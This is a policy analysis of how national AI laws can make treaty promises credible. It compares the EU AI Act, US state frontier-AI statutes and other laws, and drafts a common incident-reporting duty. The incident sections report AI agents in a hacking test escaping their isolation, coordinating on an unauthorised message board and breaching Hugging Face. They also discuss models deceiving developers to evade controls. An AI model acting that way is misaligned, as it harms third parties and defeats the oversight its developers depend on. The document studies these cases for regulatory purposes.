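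Tying the government's hands is the more valuable effect of a national law. A US president can revoke an executive order alone, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110. Repealing a statute requires public majority votes in both chambers of Congress, and either the president's signature or a veto override. Until then, courts can enforce the law against companies and sometimes against officials who refuse to apply it. If the regulator must publish reports, journalists and opposition politicians can see when enforcement stops. Companies that have already paid to comply may also resist a repeal that would let new competitors avoid the expense.

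Other governments can observe most of this without sending anyone, by reading the law, the budget, the court judgments and the list of fines. They cannot easily see a regulator quietly being lenient with a favoured company, or a secret decision to exempt a military project. A foreign diplomat may also misread what is public, for instance by taking a large maximum fine as proof that the regulator is likely to impose it.

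### The aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, destroy the ozone layer. In March 1978, US regulators banned them as propellants in most spray cans, giving manufacturers until that December to stop using them. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The US Senate approved it in March 1988 by 83 votes to 0.

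The ban helped the United States, which could then ask other countries to do what it had already done. But nine years passed between the ban and the treaty, and for part of that time national rules made agreement harder. In the talks that led to the Vienna Convention of 1985, the United States and its allies proposed a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community proposed a cap on production capacity. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, points out in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* that each side was proposing the rules it already had at home. The convention set no limits on CFCs.

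Historians disagree about how much industry's substitutes mattered. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasise DuPont's commercial interest in selling these more expensive chemicals. Edward Parson's history of the negotiations gives substitutes less credit for the treaty, since most of the work on them came after companies had begun to expect controls. Benedick treats American domestic action and the science as two of several causes.

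The threat of further American regulation probably did more to win companies' support for a treaty than the aerosol ban itself. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency to force it to regulate CFCs further. American producers did not want to face new limits that their European competitors escaped, so they preferred a treaty that covered everyone. AI developers under a national reporting law might similarly want their foreign rivals to have the same duties.

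### Kyoto and the missing votes

The Kyoto Protocol shows what can happen when a government makes an international promise without support at home. On 25 July 1997, more than four months before negotiators finished the text, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound rich countries to new emissions limits without also binding developing countries in the same period. The protocol set targets only for industrialised countries. The Clinton administration signed it anyway in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed a two-thirds majority. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

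The Senate vote was public, so other governments knew they could not rely much on the American signature. No federal law required the emissions cuts either. The same opposition prevented both a law and ratification, so the lack of a law does not fully explain the failure. A statute is therefore partly evidence of credibility that already exists, because it shows that a government has won at least one difficult vote on the subject.

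Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that Kyoto's collectively negotiated targets put off countries such as the United States, and that the Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted more members by letting each country choose its own. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, which made it easy for a later president to leave, and President Trump has since done so twice.

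### A law that weakened a treaty

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing legislation in October 1998. The legislation made the American promise more credible by making it a crime to produce or use chemical weapons in the United States and by setting up a procedure for obtaining a warrant if the owner of a plant refused to admit inspectors.

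But the same Act lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country. The convention gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, which one party can request if it suspects another of cheating. The convention already protects military and commercial secrets by letting the host cover equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, so the president's power is much broader than it needed to be.

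The delay also did harm. The United States did not submit its chemical industry declaration until 2000, about three years late, because it had no law requiring companies to supply the information.

No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the president never had to use the power to block one. The exemption was still a bad precedent, because a government with something to hide could pass an identical clause and say it was only following the American example. An AI treaty should therefore state which exemptions national laws may contain, or prohibit them altogether, before parliaments write their own.

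### What companies promise without a law

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but no statute backs it. The accord has four layers, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies control and monitor their models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outsider evaluates them, and a board committee supervises the system. Any of these layers could sensibly be written into law.

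*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord adds no legal duties and that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass their audits while doing very different things. The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it would risk its reputation and possibly a legal case for deceiving its customers, but it could leave the accord at any time without breaking any law.

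Anthropic has shown how easily a company can withdraw a promise. In 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause developing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

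This may have been sincere. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. A statute helps because the company cannot amend it and its domestic competitors must also obey it. Foreign competitors are not bound unless their own governments pass similar laws.

### What American states can offer

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, but some states have, including California and New York. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California cannot promise Australia anything on behalf of the United States. But it can still change what American companies do, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. If California makes these companies publish their safety plans, Australian officials can read the plans too.

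US states can sometimes also coordinate with foreign governments. California linked its carbon market to Quebec's, and a federal judge rejected the first Trump administration's lawsuit against the link in 2020. A state might similarly accept the form that another country uses for reporting AI incidents. But it could not give international inspectors visas, open a military data centre to them or change export controls on chips, because these are federal matters.

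State laws on cross-border problems are also often challenged in court. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal court struck down New York's Climate Change Superfund Act, which sought $75 billion from energy producers, because the federal Clean Air Act already governs air pollution between states. This is called pre-emption, when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. No comparable federal statute on frontier AI exists yet, so a state AI law is harder to challenge on these grounds.

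### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop state AI laws since 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) give these main steps:

| Date | Step | Legal effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | The ban never became law |
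| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denies some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones | The order overrides no state law by itself |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seeks comments on a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's | None until the FTC adopts it, and perhaps little afterwards |
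| 23 July 2026 | Two members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | The bill has not passed |
| 19 November 2026 | One of them, Lori Trahan, proposes to let stricter state laws stand | Trahan has published an outline but not the full text |

None of this has produced a federal statute that overrides state AI laws. Litigation continues under a Super Intelligence Task Force that the Justice Department announced on 5 November. It takes over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinates the department's related civil lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

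Federal pressure can work even without a court ruling. In February, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that an AI safety bill was "unfixable". A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. States don't always give way to pressure. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in the spring, although the tech industry had asked for a veto.

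Colorado is the clearest state example of how fragile AI statutes can be. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its 2024 AI Act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled or the Act's main duties had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies on giving people notice. Sequeira notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that the FTC's July proposal still used the old law as its example.

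The midterm elections of November 2026 changed what Congress is likely to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Trahan, a Democrat, may go ahead with the FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A treaty needs the same two-thirds vote in the Senate, so an American promise on AI would need Republican support either way.

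Pre-emption could help or harm American credibility, depending on what replaces the state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would have suspended state laws for three years. One safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Foreign governments would be worse off under such a law if the federal duties were weaker than the state ones. Trahan's newer plan would set a federal minimum and let states go further, so other countries could rely on that minimum across the United States, whatever individual state legislatures did.

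There is still a fair argument for federal rules. State legislatures passed 131 AI laws in 2025, by the trade group CCIA's count, and few foreign ministries could keep track of them all. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia wants states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Those are the risks an international agency would deal with. Crowell & Moring report that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress in September for a federal framework that included international coordination and left state laws in place.

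### Exemptions, weak enforcement and repeal

A national-security exemption would damage credibility more in an AI law than it has in the chemical weapons Act. Few governments now admit to wanting chemical weapons, but most large ones want military AI. If a developer could avoid testing by signing a defence contract, a rival government would assume that the most dangerous models were exempt. Some exemption is probably unavoidable, but it would do less damage if the law required a minister to approve each use in writing, send the file to an inspector with security clearance, and publish the number of exemptions every year.

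Weak enforcement makes a strict law worth little. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if:

probability of being caught × fine > gain from breaking the law

If a company saves $50 million by skipping a test and the regulator catches 40 per cent of such cases, the fine has to exceed $125 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. A foreign government can look up the maximum fine but has to estimate how often violations are caught, so published inspections and past penalties are useful evidence.

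If a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that parliament will repeal a law, the chance that the law survives five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If the rival also thinks there is only an 80 per cent chance that the regulator will be enforcing it by then, the chance that the promise still holds is 0.59 × 0.8, or 47 per cent. That is just below the 50 per cent chance that a country in the second game needed before it would regulate.

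Expiry dates protect a country from outdated AI rules, but they also give other governments reason to think its international promise may end soon. Parliament could instead make the basic duties permanent, let the regulator revise only the technical details, and require it to publish its reasons and give several months' notice before weakening any of those details.

### How another government could judge a law

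A foreign ministry could ask seven questions about another country's AI law. One bad answer can outweigh all the good ones, so the ministry should not just count the good answers. For example, if the president can exempt a model from the law, a well-funded regulator that can impose large fines offers little assurance about that model.

| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the developers and models that worry us? | Definitions, thresholds and rules on models still in testing | Duties begin only when a company releases a model |
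| Can the government that made the promise carry it out? | The constitution and the votes needed for a treaty | A unanimous Senate vote against the terms, as before Kyoto |
| Has it paid for enforcement? | Budgets, staff numbers and testing equipment | An institute with money but no legal powers |
| What happens to a company that breaks the law? | Maximum fines, court cases and past penalties | No penalty beyond embarrassment, as in the White House accord |
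| Who can grant exemptions? | National-security clauses and emergency powers | One official can block an inspection, as under the US chemical weapons Act |
| How hard is it to repeal? | Voting rules, expiry dates and pending lawsuits | A legislature replaces the law before it takes effect, as in Colorado |
| Can outsiders see whether it works? | Published reports and rules on sharing information abroad | Auditors report only to the company's board |

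## Which provisions of national laws an international agreement could adopt

Negotiators of an AI treaty could take much of their text from existing laws. By December 2026, several governments had passed rules on safety plans, outside audits and accident reports, which an international agency would also want from developers. A clause that other countries or a treaty can adopt is called a model provision. Some existing clauses would work almost anywhere, but others depend on the courts, employment law or politics of the jurisdiction that passed them.

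### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP falls into this category. Providers must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail. Companies may follow the Code or show compliance another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

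Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) came first, followed by New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and apply most duties only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

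South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, along with other criteria. China has no compute threshold. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, and its general cybersecurity rules deal with incidents.

| Law | Who is covered | Published safety plan | Testing and outside audit | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk (above 10²⁵ FLOP) | A summary where needed, under the Code | Testing required; the Code adds outside evaluators in most cases | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
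| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, most duties only for large ones | Yes | Summary of risk assessments; no audit | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Yes | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Yes, from 2028 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Advanced systems at 10²⁶ FLOP or more | No; results go to the ministry | Risk assessment; no audit | 22 January 2026 |
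| China's 2023 measures | Public generative AI services | No | Security assessment for services that could sway public opinion | 15 August 2023 |

| Law | First incident report | Whistleblower protection | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes, through a separate EU directive | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
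| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | None in the Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York | As in California, with fewer remedies | As in New York |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No fixed deadline, but developers need a system for handling incidents | None in the Act | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |
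| China | 1 to 4 hours for larger incidents under the cybersecurity rules | None specific to AI | Up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |

Two other national laws add little on frontier models. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties for developers, and Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, sorts AI systems mainly by how risky their uses are.

### Which clauses would work elsewhere

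**Registration** would be the easiest to adopt. California's SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders can't be sure whom it covers. In January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under the law, and OpenAI was the only large one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). New York and Illinois fixed this by requiring large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and a contact person. Both states will publish a list of the developers that have filed and charge them the cost of running the system. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the conditions for systemic risk, according to Taylor Wessing. An international agency could build its own register from such lists.

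A treaty could also adopt the states' rules on **safety plans**, but these would achieve less. The three laws require plans to cover the same ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer sets its own standards for each topic and can be fined by the state for not meeting them, which gives it a reason to keep the plan vague. It can also weaken its plan, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An agency that wanted to compare companies would have to write some of the standards itself.

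Illinois's law has the best provisions on **audits**. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the developer's internal controls and names everyone who took part in the audit. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this independent verification as the law's significant new element.

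The Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own plan and published what it had to, so a company with a poor plan could pass. The law also relies on "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist yet for frontier AI safety. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report. A treaty could keep the law's rules on independence and access, add a common test procedure, and let the regulator read the full report.

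**Whistleblower protection** depends much more on domestic law. In California, an employee who sues must show that reporting a danger probably contributed to the employer's retaliation. The employer must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation and the anonymous internal channel, but not these rules on proof or the clauses on injunctions and legal fees. A treaty could require a ban and a safe reporting channel, and leave the remedies to each country's courts. The state laws protect reports to state and federal authorities but do not mention foreign or international ones, so a treaty would have to add them.

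**Penalties** vary too much between countries for a treaty to copy. A company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, $1 million for a first violation in New York, and about $20,000 in South Korea. A treaty could set a minimum fine as a share of turnover, but many governments would probably resist. The usual compromise is to require "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties, which lets a government set them very low.

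### Where the laws conflict

The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, but the same model falls below the American and South Korean thresholds. Later training can bring a model above a threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the three state laws apply because they count both amounts, which total 1.1 × 10²⁶.

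Negotiators could use both thresholds, requiring registration and incident reporting, which cost little, above 10²⁵ FLOP and audits only above 10²⁶. California already has a procedure for changing its threshold. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account thresholds in international standards and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A treaty would need a similar procedure because it is hard to keep a compute threshold meaningful.

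The states' revenue test would work badly abroad. A government laboratory may have no revenue, and a new company could train a dangerous model before it had many customers. New York and Illinois also define a developer as a person or a "nongovernmental organization", which excludes government laboratories, though a treaty would have to cover them.

All three state laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. That is understandable in a state law, but a treaty that gave every government the same exemption would let each decide for itself what was lawful.

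The most serious conflict is over what counts as an incident. The American states require a report in four situations:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
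- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The EU's list is broader. It includes serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

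One California law defines an incident in two ways. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident under the whistleblower chapter if it causes a loss of property, but it counts under the reporting chapter only if it leads to death or injury.

### A common duty to report incidents

A duty drawn from the EU Code, California's law and New York's law could read as follows:

1. A developer must report any case in which one of its models, released or not, has caused a death, a serious injury, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the theft or escape of a model's weights, or a break-in to someone else's computer system. It must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, unless this happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.
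2. The developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has happened, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.
3. The report goes to the regulator in the developer's country, to the regulator in any country where there are victims, and to the victims themselves. The developer's regulator sends a copy to the international agency.
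4. Regulators and the agency keep the report confidential and may use it only to protect people and investigate the incident. Each year, the agency publishes anonymous totals.

The definition of an incident mostly follows the EU Code, because the US state laws would exclude nearly every break-in that doesn't hurt anyone. The clause on deception comes from California's law, but omits the requirement to show increased catastrophic risk because that would lead to long arguments.

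The 72-hour reporting deadline comes from New York's law. The period can start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait until it is certain. The EU Code allows five days to report a cyberattack and ten to report a death, but it has the best schedule of the three for later reports. It also lets a developer record that it does not yet know something, which makes a short deadline more realistic.

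The provisions on who receives reports needed the most new drafting. The California Legislature's text lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator. None of the three sets of rules expressly requires the developer to warn the victim, although Australia most needed that warning in the Medicare case.

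The artificialintelligenceact.eu text of the Code lets a company put similar incidents in one report. This is a good way to limit the number of reports regulators receive, which could otherwise be too high, since OpenAI alone has had to notify more than 100 organizations. The Code also calls for data on near misses that seem connected to an incident, and defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Failed break-ins could be included in that data instead of being reported separately.

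### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

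If OpenAI's clock started on 20 July, the rules would have worked like this:

| Rule | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Doubtful | 4 August |
| New York and Illinois, had their laws been in force | Doubtful, for the same reason | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it covers a model still in testing | 25 July |
| The common duty above | Yes | 23 July |

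California's law was in force and OpenAI has its headquarters there. But there are no reports that the breach injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception might have required OpenAI to report it. The agents had escaped controls meant to isolate them, and California could argue that they did so by deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that they had merely found a gap in the controls, or that the attack did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests might not help the company, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not whether the agents would deceive OpenAI. For similar reasons, the California law probably did not require a report on the Medicare intrusion either.

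The EU position is also unclear. The AI Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Yet the European Commission's *Recital 115* includes serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and the Code covers a model's entire lifecycle. These provisions are consistent if the duty covers development work on a model already on the market but not experiments on an unreleased one. On that reading, the most dangerous models would be exempt before release, when their developers know least about them.

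Under the common duty, OpenAI would have reported by 23 July to a US regulator and to Hugging Face, which is based in New York. The report would have given the dates, the model involved, what OpenAI knew of the chain of events and how it was responding. The regulator would have told the international agency, and OpenAI would have had to send an update by 20 August. No such US regulator exists yet, because Congress has not given any federal office the job of receiving these reports.

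The report would have come ten days after the attack ended, too late to prevent it. It could still have helped others, since the agency could have asked every large developer to search its records for similar behaviour. If OpenAI had been watching more closely and its staff had noticed the break-in on 12 July, the report would have been due on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

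### How clauses spread from one law to another

A company sometimes applies the strictest rule it faces to its operations worldwide, because running two systems would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the rule comes from the EU. CSET suggests that the safety chapter of the EU's Code may shape what other governments expect of frontier developers. Safety plans spread especially easily, because anyone can read them once companies put them online. But an incident report sent to the EU helps a regulator in Nairobi only if the EU shares it.

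State legislatures have been quick to copy one another's AI laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York had passed its own bill that June but then rewrote it to follow California's more closely. New York's governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced a compute-based test with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three laws.

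Illinois took the whistleblower section of its AI safety law from California and the 72-hour deadline, register and penalties from New York, then added an audit requirement. New York had dropped audits and whistleblower protection from earlier drafts of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Because of such differences, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes an "emerging patchwork".

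Copying also spreads mistakes. New York's law penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a statement, but it defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Illinois copied the undefined term. Its law also keeps employees' reports confidential if made under section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably work out what the legislators meant, but negotiators should correct such errors before translating the text into several languages.

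**Technical standards** can spread a rule without new legislation. In the EU, a company that follows a European harmonised standard will be presumed to comply with the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya. Until such a standard exists, companies can rely on the Code. The American states require each large developer to explain how it incorporates international standards into its safety plan. If an international body published a standard for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI would have to address the standard in its plan, although it could explain that it takes a different approach.

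Governments can also accept compliance with each other's rules, known as **mutual recognition**. All three state laws already contain most of the wording needed. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the federal rules then complies with the state's, and breaking the federal rules also violates the state's. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report. A country could adopt this clause and replace "federal law" with "the law of another party to the treaty".

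A difference in one provision can block recognition of a whole law. Illinois would accept a federal law in place of its entire Act, but only if the federal law also requires outside audits. A country that applied the same test to foreign laws could not accept California's, which does not require such audits. Governments could avoid this problem by recognising one duty at a time, starting with incident reports.

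Finally, negotiators can put a national rule into a treaty. In 1977, the US Congress made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that their foreign competitors could still pay bribes. The United States spent years persuading other governments to adopt a similar rule, which they did in the OECD's 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention. Some countries did not allow criminal cases against companies, so the convention let them use other penalties that were strong enough to deter bribery. An AI treaty could similarly let countries use different remedies for whistleblowers, as long as those remedies are effective. The twenty-year delay is a discouraging precedent, but countries might agree on a deadline for reporting incidents sooner, because it would cost companies far less than giving up bribes.

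### When the international text comes first

National parliaments can also adopt rules drafted by an international body. A UN commission published a Model Law on Electronic Commerce in 1996, and more than 80 countries have since based legislation on it. A model law is not binding, so a parliament can change any part that does not suit it. The IAEA similarly publishes a handbook of model clauses for nuclear legislation. An AI agency could publish a model clause on incident reporting long before governments agreed on inspections, and a country with few specialist lawyers could adopt it in a single session of parliament.

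The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding agreement of this kind. The Council, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

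The convention requires each party to adopt or maintain laws or other measures that protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the risks of AI. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's principles directly or deal with the risks in another way, and must declare which it has chosen. As under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, parties report to a conference of all the parties, but no international inspector checks their reports.

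A country could therefore ratify the convention and still have no rule that would have applied to the Hugging Face breach. The convention sets no compute threshold or deadline for reporting incidents. It exempts the protection of national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention is most useful as an example of how to bring countries with different legal systems into one agreement. Its parties could add a protocol with a precise reporting duty, but they would still need national legislation to bind developers.

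### Whose choices would spread

Governments outside this small group of jurisdictions could object that early laws turn the choices of a few rich places into world rules. For example, the three state laws set a damage threshold of $1 billion, which is small compared with California's economy but roughly a seventh of Barbados's annual output. An AI agent could ruin a large Barbadian bank without meeting California's definition of a "catastrophe".

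The laws also leave out matters that other countries care about. A developer in California must list the languages its model supports but does not have to publish separate safety results for each one. A Kenyan regulator would learn that a model supports Swahili, but not whether its safeguards work in that language.

Some of these choices started with companies. California's legislature noted that the major developers were already making safety plans voluntarily, as an industry practice, before the law required them. If New York, Illinois and then a treaty adopt the same clause, a practice that a few companies designed for themselves will become an international duty.

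If national laws waited for an international agreement, companies would continue to set industry practice themselves, so poorer countries would not necessarily gain influence. Laws are at least public, and other governments can propose changes to them. A treaty could measure damage relative to the size of the affected country's economy and require safety results for each language a developer advertises. It could also pay for experts from poorer countries to attend the committees that write technical standards, where companies that can afford to send staff have an advantage.

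The objection is much weaker against a 72-hour deadline or a rule that auditors must be independent. These provisions are as useful to Barbados as to California, and probably more so, because Barbados has fewer people of its own who can find out what went wrong.
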